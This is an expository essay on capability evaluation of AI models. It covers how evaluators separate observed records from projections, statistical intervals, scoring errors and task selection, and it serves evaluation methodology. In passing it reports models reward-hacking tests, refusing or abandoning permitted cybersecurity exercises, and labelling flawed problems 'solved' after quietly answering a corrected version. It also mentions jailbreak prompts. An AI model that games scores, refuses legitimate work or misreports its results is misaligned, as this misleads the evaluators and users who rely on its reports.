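# Telling past track records from projected abilities in AI capability evaluation

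## What a track record shows and what a claim of ability adds

In an AI capability evaluation, an evaluator gives an artificial intelligence system a set of tasks, scores the results and draws a conclusion about what the system can do. Developers and regulators rely on these tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and organisations use them to judge whether a system could take over some of their work (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*). The test produces a track record, which consists of the system's attempts, their outcomes and the conditions under which it made them. Most conclusions people draw are projections, meaning claims about attempts that nobody has observed yet, which may involve new tasks, new conditions or a later model.

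### Four sentences about one result

Suppose an evaluator gives a language model 19 programming tasks, each of which would take a skilled programmer between one and four hours, and the model solves 14. People who hear of the result might pass it on in any of these forms:

- It solved 14 of 19 tasks.
- It can do tasks of this kind.
- It will do them at our firm.
- Its successor will do longer ones.

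"It solved 14 of 19 tasks" reports part of the record. Carro and colleagues would also want the model's name and version, how the evaluator gained access to it, its settings, the tools it had and how much computing it could use. The 14 also depends on what counts as solving a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the evaluation organisation METR publishes its measurements, describes how METR checks its runs for reward hacks, in which a model obtains the score without doing the task as intended. Human reviewers then decide how to score the suspicious runs. A different rule for scoring such runs could change 14 to 12 without any change in what the model did.

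A benchmark is a collection of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets different people run the same test. The task suite is the set of tasks the evaluator ran, here the 19. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and runs it step by step. Epoch AI, a research organisation, defines the score on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, as the percentage of problems a model solved with a specific agent, so the score applies to the model and agent together. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a system is expected to succeed at a given rate, often 50 per cent. METR estimates it from a curve fitted to results on more than a hundred tasks. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster.

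The claim "It can do tasks of this kind" goes beyond the record in two ways. It extends the result from 19 tasks to the full range of tasks the claim is about (the task population), of which the suite is a sample. It also replaces "did" with "can", so it covers occasions when nobody has run the model.

The claim "It will do them at our firm" adds a new setting, with the firm's own code, habits and standards, and replaces "can" with "will". METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people whose completion times it measured had little prior knowledge of each task. METR therefore compares a task in its suite to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in the stated time, and warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as eight hours of an experienced employee's work. Readers often assume the results carry over to the workplace anyway. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how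 posts about METR's chart imply or state that models may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

The claim "Its successor will do longer ones" is about a system that has not yet attempted any tasks, and about tasks outside the suite. The suite may stop giving reliable measurements before the trend toward longer tasks ends. In May 2026, METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

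### The conditional analysis of capability

All three projections depend on what "can" means, which the field has not settled. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, found no agreed definition of "capabilities". It argued that an account of risk should rest on what a system can do in general, and that researchers still lack a good way to infer this from limited tests.

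In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) start from an old idea about human abilities, that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. Similarly, they say a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Their full definition starts with a fixed way of testing for the ability. The model then has the ability if, under some set of background conditions, it is reliably true across the test questions that an output succeeds whenever the best explanation of that output is that it aims at the task. They use "trying" as shorthand for an output being best explained this way, and leave open whether models have intentions.

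Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Before testing him, someone has to decide what would count as showing the ability. Testers could give him a mixture of real and forged vases and compare his verdicts with what is already known about each, or they could ask him to list the features that give a forgery away. Harding and Sharadin call this choice an operationalisation. It generates the test questions and sets what counts as success on each. If the testers use only Yuan dynasty vases, Kevin's successes are evidence of his ability with Ming vases only as far as the two kinds resemble each other. A benchmark is an operationalisation turned into a fixed set of questions and a metric, and they hold that every benchmark leaves some gap between the ability it measures and the ability that matters in use.

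The background conditions include the lighting, the time Kevin has with each vase and whether he may touch the glaze. For a language model they include the wording of the prompt, the settings and the scaffold. Bad light hurts Kevin's performance, which is his use of an ability on a particular occasion, but not his competence, which is the underlying ability to spot forgeries. Similarly, many models do better when a prompt leads them to reason step by step, and "jailbreak" prompts draw answers from models that refuse the same request in plain words. It is more natural to suppose that the prompt revealed an ability than that it created one. A record of performance is therefore often a lower bound on capability, meaning that the true ability is at least as high as the record shows, unless luck or some shortcut inflated the score.

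The clause about trying is there because of shortcuts. Kevin might judge every vase correctly because he has seen them all before, with their labels. Or he might be sorting worn vases from well-kept ones in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Either way, he may do badly on the next collection. Harding and Sharadin cite a similar case in language models, where researchers found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had largely memorised a dataset of cause-and-effect pairs used to test causal reasoning.

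Under one proposed behavioural test, an output counts as an attempt at a task if it changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the tester changes something that does not. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer, 57, is correct whether the model added the numbers or followed the instruction. If the tester changes 23 to 24, a model that was adding will answer 58, while a model that was following the instruction will still answer 57.

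An evaluator who follows Harding and Sharadin's protocol generates many questions, runs them under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail the test for trying, and checks how reliably the rest succeed. In the programming example, suppose that two of the five failures were refusals because the model mistook a harmless security task for an attack. Its record on genuine attempts is then 14 of 17, or 82 per cent, compared with 74 per cent on all 19. The higher figure is the better guide to competence, but the firm should plan with the lower one because it will encounter refusals too. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) similarly distinguishes capabilities from propensities, or tendencies. A system with strong communication skills but little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion tasks. Harding and Sharadin likewise recommend measuring how often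 a model tries in order to predict what it will do in practice.

They also separate general abilities from specific ones, which belong to a particular setting. An auctioneer who only ever receives vases that Kevin has memorised can safely employ him, although Kevin has no general ability to spot Ming forgeries. Conversely, if a company puts a perfect filter on a model's outputs, the model keeps its general ability to write hate speech, but the filtered product cannot do it. So if a firm's work closely resembles the 14 solved tasks, "it will do them at our firm" may be true even though "it can do tasks of this kind" is false.

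### Hard cases

If nobody has asked a system to do a task, it has no record on that task, but it may still be true that it would succeed if asked, just as Kevin may have had his ability before anyone showed him a vase. The lack of a record is not evidence against the ability. This is the usual situation, since most abilities have no benchmark of their own and people infer them from results on related or more general tests. The inference may well be sound, but it is entirely a projection.

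A single success shows only that success is possible. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks each fragment of text at random. With enough luck it would produce any answer that a language model has ever given, including the right ones, but nobody would credit it with the ability to answer correctly. For some purposes, one success is enough. A correct proof of a theorem is worth having however many attempts failed before it, and Harding and Sharadin accept that for some harmful outputs, a single situation in which the model produces them may be cause for concern. But the firm in the example needs to know whether the next attempt will succeed, and one success is very little evidence of that.

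A system that succeeds only with a particular tool is harder to classify. Suppose the model solves 14 tasks when its scaffold includes a debugger, a program for finding faults in code, and three when it does not. Harding and Sharadin require only that *some* set of conditions yield reliable success, so the debugger does not disqualify the model. Their clause about trying does exclude set-ups in which the model merely repeats an answer given in the prompt. Many set-ups fall between these two cases, and the safest course is to follow Epoch AI and attribute the result to the model and its agent together. If the firm's security rules forbid the debugger, the relevant result is the three tasks solved without it.

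### Objections and replies

Much of the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as "trying". The behavioural test cannot distinguish two activities that would produce the same outputs in every condition. It also fails where any change to the input matters to the task, as in translation. A finite set of outputs always fits more than one explanation. Harding and Sharadin concede all of this. They offer the test as one workable version of the idea, and expect that some cases will require researchers to examine the model's internal computation.

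They also discuss a problem that philosophers know from the case of human ability. Suppose training works so well that no prompt gets a model to attempt hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but most people would say that the training had removed the ability. They therefore require that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, and they measure availability by the probability that the model produces the relevant text. This handles the example, but because probability comes in degrees, someone has to decide how high it must be for the action to count as available.

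The same goes for "reliably". Harding and Sharadin name no success rate. They say the threshold depends on the ability in question, and that an evaluator should trust a result less when the model genuinely attempted only a narrow range of questions. That seems right, but "it can do tasks of this kind" is incomplete until the speaker gives a success rate and says what it is a rate of. METR gives an example with GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model whose 50 per cent horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. "Succeeds half the time" is therefore accurate for the group as a whole but wrong for most of the tasks in it.

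Evaluators can draw the line between a model and its scaffold in different places. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function, which takes text and scores every possible next fragment. They count everything else as background conditions, including the rule for choosing among the fragments. They regard this as a convention, useful because evaluators vary those other parts from test to test. In their view, whatever stays fixed in every test may as well count as part of the model, and a model combined with a very elaborate scaffold would be a new model. A customer who buys a finished product has reason to draw the line around the whole product, because the customer cannot take it apart. Either choice works as long as the claim states which one it uses.

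The paper does not dwell on a weakness in its definition, the word "some". Success under one set of conditions is enough to establish an ability, but an evaluator can never try every set to show that the ability is absent, so failures alone prove little. A narrower definition is easier to check: a capability is what a system would reliably succeed at, under stated conditions, if someone directed it at the task.

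### A score is already an inference

Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that offering even a plain percentage as a measure of ability assumes a theory of how ability produces scores. An evaluator who averages correct answers has adopted classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations. It treats each observed score as a true score plus a random error that averages out to zero and is unrelated to ability.

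For language models the second half of that assumption fails, because phrasing, settings and context push results in consistent directions. Jo and Wilson write the result on question *i* as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the model's ability on the question, s(xᵢ) the effect of the way the question is phrased, r(h) the effect of settings such as the randomness of the output, g(c) the effect of context, and εᵢ random error. A longer test shrinks the random error. It does nothing about an effect that all the questions share, for instance because the same few people wrote them in the same style.

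Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models, with one to seven billion parameters, on eight tasks from two benchmarks, putting each question in 20 wordings. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over the rewordings by up to 15 percentage points. The direction of the difference varied with the model and the task, so no single correction would fix the scores. On a task about judging causes, the smaller of two Qwen models scored higher than the larger on the original wording but lower across the rewordings, and two Gemma models switched order in the same way. A smaller trial with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and its "mini" version found shifts of up to about eight points on a film recommendation task and somewhat larger ones on graduate-level science questions. All of these models are well behind those of late 2026, which may be steadier, but a test with one wording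 per question could not show whether they are.

Rewording a question produces new attempts, but Jo and Wilson also scored the same answers under different theories of ability. Item response theory, which many standardised tests use, estimates a hidden ability from the difficulty of the questions a test-taker gets right, so two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability scores. It mostly ranked the models as plain averaging did, but separated some that averaging could not distinguish. Two other theories break ability down into skills. One could attribute poor film recommendations only to weak social reasoning. The other accounted for world knowledge separately, attributed the poor recommendations partly to a lack of it, and gave the same models markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

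Published measurements of leading models show the same dependence. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, recent models' 50 per cent horizons fell by up to 20 per cent, although no model had attempted anything new. When ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for the human testers' failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of that analysis. Some conclusions from a record depend much less on the method of analysis than others, and an evaluator can identify them by running the analysis more than one way.

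Jo and Wilson ask evaluators to publish an "Evaluation Card" that states what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation the test averages over or holds fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under another theory. They consider two objections. Engineers may want a quick number to guide the next round of development, and others may care only whether a benchmark predicts what happens in real use. Jo and Wilson accept both aims as legitimate, but they reply that people end up using quick numbers to support claims about progress or safety that the numbers weren't designed for, and that an explicit theory makes clear what a score is supposed to predict. The firm in the example could reasonably say that it needs a forecast and no theory of mind, but it would still have to decide which variations in prompt and setting its forecast should cover.

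### Capability as a stable pattern

One could also define capability by regularities in performance alone, without a hidden ability behind them. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, by Li, Yuan and Xu of the Chinese company Baidu (2026), does roughly this. It defines capability as a model's stable pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. It groups items by the information the model has to work from, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the form the answer must take. The paper uses groups because a single failure is too noisy to count as a weakness and a whole benchmark is too mixed to show where a weakness lies.

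This suits their purpose of finding out what to change in training, and it stays close to the record. Yet one of their own cases better fits the older distinction between competence and performance. After further training, a model's score on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 47 per cent to 25.14. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because a fault in the training had stopped it from learning where to end. With the fault repaired and the training data unchanged, the model scored 66.44. Li and colleagues conclude that its reasoning had not weakened. That conclusion requires distinguishing what the model could work out from what the scoring rule gave it credit for, and the pattern of scores alone does not show the difference.

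The choice between the two views matters less when a system does one fixed job. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites an argument by the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo that task-level testing suits specialised systems, while general ones call for tests of ability. If a program only sorts invoices, a long and stable record on invoices is nearly all the evidence anyone needs. A claim about unfamiliar tasks requires a reason to expect the pattern to continue. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) says that a measure of capability should improve on a score in two ways. It should not depend on which tasks were in the test, and it should predict results on cases the system has not seen. The paper adds that few tests have this kind of predictive power.

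### The questions in order

Getting from "it solved 14 of 19 tasks" to any of the other three sentences requires answering several questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier. The first is how many attempts the record contains, since 14 successes in 19 single tries are compatible with a fairly wide range of underlying rates. The second is which tasks they were, and whether anyone chose them to represent the work in question. The third is how much effort went into getting the system's best performance, because otherwise nobody knows how far the record falls below the system's ability.

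Those answers determine what the record can support. A reader then needs to know which new tasks the claim covers and how they differ from the old ones in length and difficulty. The firm also needs to know whose code the model would work on, which tools it would have, how much supervision it would get, and how serious a mistake would be. The last question is which model the claim is about, because the successor has attempted none of the 19 tasks.

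## Counting attempts and estimating a success rate

Dividing successes by attempts gives a success rate, but both counts can be wrong. A scoring program may pass an attempt that did not accomplish the task, or fail one because a tool crashed. Even when the counts are right, another batch of attempts would have given a somewhat different rate. Suppose the firm in the earlier example extends its test to 200 programming tasks, with one attempt at each, and the log records 150 successes. Someone has to read the log for scoring errors before anyone quotes a success rate of 75 per cent.

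### False failures and false successes

In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described what it had found in its logs of 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity exercises. Nine models from two unnamed developers had each attempted 71 exercises ten times. To solve an exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", and submit it through a special tool. The newest model from each developer solved 55 per cent of the exercises at least once. Staff then read a sample of the transcripts from failed attempts, which are full logs of what a model wrote and did, and used programs to count the problems they had noticed.

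One model refused to take part in about 30 per cent of its attempts. It repeatedly typed variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that" into the submission tool, and called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The institute concluded that it could not comment on the model's ability at tasks the model had never tried. Other models made an initial effort, then declared the exercise impossible or asked the user for help, and stopped using their tools. The institute does not know how many more exercises the models would have solved without these faults.

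All of these are false failures, and the staff had started by reading failed attempts. An evaluator who reads only failures will find reasons to raise the score but none to lower it. METR also checks successes for reward hacks, using language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand.

Some false successes come from trusting a model's own report. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of problems in engineering mechanics. Each pair had a sound problem and a flawed version in which they had changed a value or an assumption to make the situation impossible. In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down, and the loads lift its left end by about 3.5 millimetres. The flawed version includes a gauge reading of downward movement at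 that end.

Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent Anthropic models gave 90 replies to flawed problems, and 12 of those replies did not reject the problem. All 12 pointed out the flaw, but in 11 the model then answered a corrected problem and marked the original as "solved". AI raters classified the replies, and a numerical check of the answers agreed with their classifications. A program that read only the status would have counted a success where an engineer who read the whole reply would have known about the flaw.

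Models can also make the opposite mistake and reject sound problems. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, rejected 14 of the sound problems, and its only reason each time was that the sums were too hard to do by hand. Its rejection of ten of the 30 flawed problems therefore may not show even a modest ability to detect flaws. The answer options also affected the results. When Yang and Wang retested four models with the status "flawed" in place of "cannot solve", and asked them to explain the defect, three rejected significantly more flawed problems, but three solved fewer of the sound ones.

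The answer key may also be wrong. Yang and Wang cite an audit that revised almost half the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. For their own test, they solved every problem by two independent methods and required the answers to agree to one part in a million. Proofs and essays have no answer key, so someone has to judge them. In First Proof, a challenge of ten research-level mathematics problems, AI systems confidently produced proofs for all ten, and The Sociable reported that two passed expert review. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that correctness was hard to establish without experts. If a language model grades the answers, the evaluator has to test it, and the UK AI Security Institute published a statistical method for this in July 2025.

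Suppose the firm's reviewers read all 200 transcripts, find that 15 of the 150 successes were reward hacks, and score those as failures. They also find that a tool crashed in ten attempts, all of which failed. It is better to repair the tool and repeat these attempts than to drop them, because a tool has more chances to crash during a long task, so dropping them would probably leave an easier set. (If some of the affected attempts had succeeded, the reviewers should repeat those as well, because repeating only failures gives the model extra chances.) Five of the repeats succeed, so the corrected count is 140 of 200, or 70 per cent. The institute recommends publishing the results of such checks with the score.

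### The interval around a rate

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range that an evaluator calculates from the results by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. The textbook method takes the observed rate and adds and subtracts a margin. It works badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100 per cent. For 23 successes in 25 attempts it gives an upper end of about 103 per cent. The Wilson interval avoids this:

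(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The interval contains every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising. For 23 of 25, it runs from 75 to 98 per cent. Yang and Wang report this interval for their sound problems, where seven models solved between 22 and 25 of 25, and they conclude that the set is too small to rank them. For the 14 of 19 in the earlier example, the interval runs from 51 to 88 per cent. For 140 of 200, it runs from 63 to 76 per cent, provided that the tasks are a random draw from the population and that success on one does not change the probability of success on another.

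Perfect records need a slightly different calculation. The true success rate cannot be higher than the observed 100 per cent, so only a lower limit is needed. If a system's true rate is p, its chance of succeeding in 20 out of 20 attempts is p²⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.86. The one-sided 95 per cent lower limit is therefore about 86 per cent. A system that fails one time in ten would still produce such a record about 12 per cent of the time.

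By the same reasoning, if none of n attempts succeeded, the upper limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n reaches a few dozen. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. No success in 128 attempts gives an upper limit of about 3/128, or 2.3 per cent.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure as a threshold below which it treats a problem as practically unsolvable for a model. That is convenient for classifying results, but a model with a true rate of 2 per cent would succeed about once in every 50 attempts. In one of the paper's own examples, a problem has five steps and a model gets each right 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, so it solves the whole problem about 0.24 per cent of the time. Such a model would have roughly a 73 per cent chance of recording no success in 128 attempts.

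The limits are very wide when there are few attempts. According to *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI runs each model four times on each problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, its list of unsolved mathematics problems. Four failures on one problem are compatible with a true success rate as high as 53 per cent. (This figure needs the exact formula, because the rule of three would give 75.) Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time requires about 300 attempts without a failure. The rule of three also helps in checking scores. If the firm's reviewers had read only 30 of the 150 successes, chosen at random, and found no reward hacks, up to about 10 per cent of the successes could still have been hacks.

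### Tasks that resemble one another

Test writers often produce tasks in families, for example by taking one program and planting five different faults in it. A model that can find one of the faults can probably find the others, so the fifth result adds less information than the first. The within-family correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. At ρ = 0 the results within a family are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 the model solves either every task in a family or none of them. If families have m tasks each, n tasks carry about as much information as

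n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the firm's 200 tasks fall into 40 families of five, with a correlation of 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the effective sample is about 67. The interval around 70 per cent widens from 63–76 to about 58–80.

A correlation of 0.5 is strong but plausible. With an overall success rate of 70 per cent, a model that has solved one task in a family has an 85 per cent chance of solving another, while a model that has failed one has a 35 per cent chance. The firm can estimate the correlation from its own log by comparing results within families. To narrow the interval, it should then write new families rather than add tasks to existing ones. Doubling the number of tasks in each existing family raises the effective sample size only from 67 to 73, and no number of additional tasks in the same 40 families could raise it above 80. Adding 40 new families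 of five tasks each would raise it to 133.

The 30 flawed problems in Yang and Wang's study came from five families of six. Of the 12 replies in which the three Anthropic models failed to reject a flawed problem, at least eight concerned the beam that lifts off its bed, and in those eight the model set the contradictory gauge reading aside and solved the rest. The three models would have looked considerably better on a test without that family, and worse on one with more problems like it. Three other models rejected all 30 flawed problems. If the 30 were independent, the lower limit on their rejection rate would be about 90 per cent. With a within-family correlation of 0.5, the 30 problems provide only about as much information as nine independent ones, and the limit drops to roughly 70 per cent.

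Repeated attempts at one task are related, like tasks in the same family. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total, but these are much less informative than single runs on 1,000 different tasks. In the result described earlier, GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, the correlation between two runs of the same task is about 0.67. Six runs on each of 30 such tasks, or 180 runs, then give about as much information as 42 independent attempts for a claim about tasks of this kind in general. All 180 runs count if the claim is only about those 30 tasks. Evaluators can build more complicated groupings into the statistical model, for example with HiBayES, a framework the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2025.

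### Once in k tries and every time in k tries

A repeated test can produce two quite different scores. One is the share of tasks that the system solves at least once in k tries, which researchers call pass@k. The other is the share it solves every time, which measures reliability. For a single task with success rate p, and tries that do not affect one another, the probabilities are:

- at least one success in k tries: 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
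- success in all k tries: pᵏ

For a suite, the evaluator must calculate the probability for each task and then average the results, as Wang and colleagues do for pass@k. Putting the suite's average success rate into the formula gives the wrong answer when success rates differ between tasks, and the error can be very large. In the GPT-5 example, the average rate is 50 per cent if the model succeeds on half its attempts at the mixed tasks. The pattern METR found gives the first row of this table, while a rate of 50 per cent on every task would give the second.

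| Pattern of success | One try | At least once in eight | Every time in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third always, a third never, a third half the time | 50% | 67% | 33% |
| Half the time on every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

With eight tries, the model can solve almost all of the mixed third, but the extra tries don't help with the third it never solves. Someone who knew only the 50 per cent average might wrongly expect either that a few repeats would solve nearly everything or that the model would be hopelessly unreliable.

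"Always" and "never" here describe a small number of runs. METR now makes six runs per task, and according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* it originally made about eight. A model with a true success rate of 80 per cent on a task would succeed in all six runs about a quarter of the time. With more runs, a model would probably fail some of the "always" tasks at least once, and it might solve a few of the "never" tasks.

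The two scores can also rank models differently. Wang and colleagues use this to explain a puzzling result from earlier research on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Trained models did better than their untrained versions when each had a few tries per problem, but worse when each had many. On their account, training pushed the success rate on some problems close to 100 per cent and lowered it on others that the untrained model had occasionally solved. The average success rate rose, but the trained models could solve fewer of the problems, even with many tries.

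Which score matters depends on what happens to the failures. If the firm has automatic tests that recognise a correct program, it can run the model eight times and keep a version that passes, so it should look at pass@8 and the cost of eight runs. Without such tests, it would have to find the correct version by hand, so reliability matters more. In computer security, an attacker may need to succeed only once, which is a reason to report pass@k there. But the 55 per cent that the UK AI Security Institute reported was a score for ten tries, so it does not show how often a single try would succeed. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each try would have about a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries.

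How much refusals lower pass@k depends on how they are spread across exercises. If the model that refused 30 per cent of the time had done so at random, it would still have attempted nearly every exercise several times, and its pass@10 score would have fallen little. If it refused the same exercises each time, those exercises counted as unsolved even though the model never tried them. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by counting the refusals for each exercise.

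### Single successes and the attempts behind them

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, solved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), it was one of dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved within a few months. Epoch AI describes such results as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics, and one correct solution is enough for that conclusion. Memorisation is also a much less plausible explanation than it would be on an ordinary benchmark, because there was no known proof to copy.

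Estimating a success rate takes more than one reported success. Even if a developer announced a single attempt in advance and it succeeded, the 95 per cent lower confidence limit on the rate would be only 5 per cent. If the developer tried an unknown number of problems and announced only the ones it solved, the successes alone would give no useful lower limit. For example, a developer with a success rate of three in a thousand who tried 1,000 problems would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success to announce.

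In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science. It called them "a selection", in a passage quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. Willison (2026) noted on a technology blog that there was no news of how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving. A comment at the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the ten were at most 1 to 5 per cent of the conjectures tried. That guess implies at least 200 conjectures at 5 per cent and at least 1,000 at 1 per cent.

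Two months later OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced that this time the release included statistics on attempted problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gave the number attempted as about 4,000. The 372 problems are 9.3 per cent of those attempted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 per cent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 per cent covered special cases. Counting only full solutions lowers the rate to about 6 per cent. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which changes the rate very little.

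This is a remarkable rate for open problems and much better evidence than ten selected successes, but it is still limited as a forecast for the next problem. Leech and colleagues note that one of the most striking results, which rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might lie, did not come from the standard procedure, so it is little evidence of what that procedure would achieve. OpenAI also said that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service, but that average excludes the failures. If the unsolved problems took just as long, the whole effort used about 32 hours for each result.

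Other efforts have published both the number of problems solved and the number attempted for a particular list. MICDE's *Scientific Challenge Atlas* (2026) cites a large project that resolved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, or 2.5 per cent. That rate is exact for those 353 problems, but as an estimate for similar problems attempted in the same way, it has a Wilson interval of 1.3 to 4.8 per cent, which does not account for resemblances among the problems. Epoch AI's list also fixes the number of runs per problem, so readers can tell how many times each unsolved problem was attempted.

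A count can also start from a list of problems and ignore the attempts. Suppose someone lists 100 famous open problems and finds six months later that AI systems have solved 30. Because the list came first, the count avoids the bias of letting developers select the problems. It would be good evidence of how quickly AI was solving famous problems, even without the number of failed attempts.

But the denominator is the number of problems, and a mathematician who wants the odds for one run of one model needs the number of attempts. If every problem had received a single attempt, the success rate per attempt would be 30 per cent. If each had received ten independent attempts with the same chance of success, a rate of about 3.5 per cent would produce the same count, and with 100 attempts at each problem, about 0.4 per cent would.

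## Choosing tasks that stand for the work in question

The confidence intervals in the previous section assume that the tasks are a random draw from the task population. Almost no suite meets that condition. If a suite has too many easy tasks, adding more tasks with the same bias narrows the interval without correcting the estimate.

### Naming the population

The firm in the running example wants to know how often a model will succeed "at our programming work". Before judging whether a suite samples that work, the firm has to define the work precisely enough for two people to agree on whether a given job belongs. One usable definition is "every programming job our staff finished in the past year that took between 30 minutes and two days". The firm can then list those jobs, and a random sample of 200 would justify the usual intervals, at least for last year's work.

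Evaluators of general-purpose systems have no such list. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledges that the distribution of tasks behind its suite is not well defined. For example, none of its self-contained tasks involves working with other people, although most human projects that last for months do. If a model had a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could complete a three-year project alone or only with a manager's usual feedback.

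Without a list of the work's tasks, an evaluator can compare the suite with the work on features such as the length of the job, how much it depends on existing code and how clear the request is. A mismatch matters only if success varies with the feature. According to METR's note, OpenAI found that price did not correlate with a model's success rate on one set of freelance programming jobs, so including too many expensive jobs would have changed the result little. Subject matter has a much larger effect. METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The note puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

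### Suites assembled by convenience

Evaluators usually choose tasks that they can run, score and time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, all from 12 open-source Python projects. Such projects are convenient because they supply the code, a written report of each bug and automatic tests for grading a fix. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks because they do not run reliably on its systems.

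Leaving out those 16 tasks does little harm. Earlier runs had solved 11 of them at least once, so they are not unusually hard, and they could change a score by at most 3.2 points. Using only tasks that a program can grade is a more serious problem. Developers use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, so models have probably had more practice at gradable work than at work that needs a human judge. According to METR's note, this makes it hard to write gradable tasks that do not overestimate performance in real use. In general, choosing tasks for convenience biases a result when the reason for including a task is related to success at it.

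METR also has to know how long each task takes a person. According to a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, several researcher-years went into an incomplete set of human timings. The work of timing people is one reason long tasks are scarce. Transformer criticises METR for timing a small and biased sample of its own peers, and METR accepts that top engineers would be faster than the professionals it timed.

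METR's note adds that most benchmark developers write tasks that models cannot do yet but might in one or two years. This is sensible for tracking progress, but it means that a suite's mix of difficulty reflects the state of AI at the time, and real work may have a different mix.

### Reweighting a result

If a suite contains the right kinds of task in the wrong proportions, an evaluator can reweight the result. Suppose a vendor tests a model on 140 short tasks and 60 long ones. The model solves 126 of the short tasks (90 per cent) and 18 of the long ones (30 per cent). At the firm, only 30 per cent of jobs are short. The expected success rates are:

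- in the suite: 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72%
- in the firm's work: 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 30% = 48%

Reweighting can also change which model scores higher. A second model that solves 80 per cent of short tasks and 50 per cent of long ones would score 71 per cent on the suite, slightly below the first, but would overtake it on the firm's work with 59 per cent.

The firm has to decide whether to weight results by number of jobs or by working hours. If short jobs take one hour and long ones eight, the first model completes 48 per cent of the jobs, but those jobs account for only 33 per cent of the working hours. The firm would need the first figure to estimate how many jobs it will have to redo and the second to estimate how much labour it might save.

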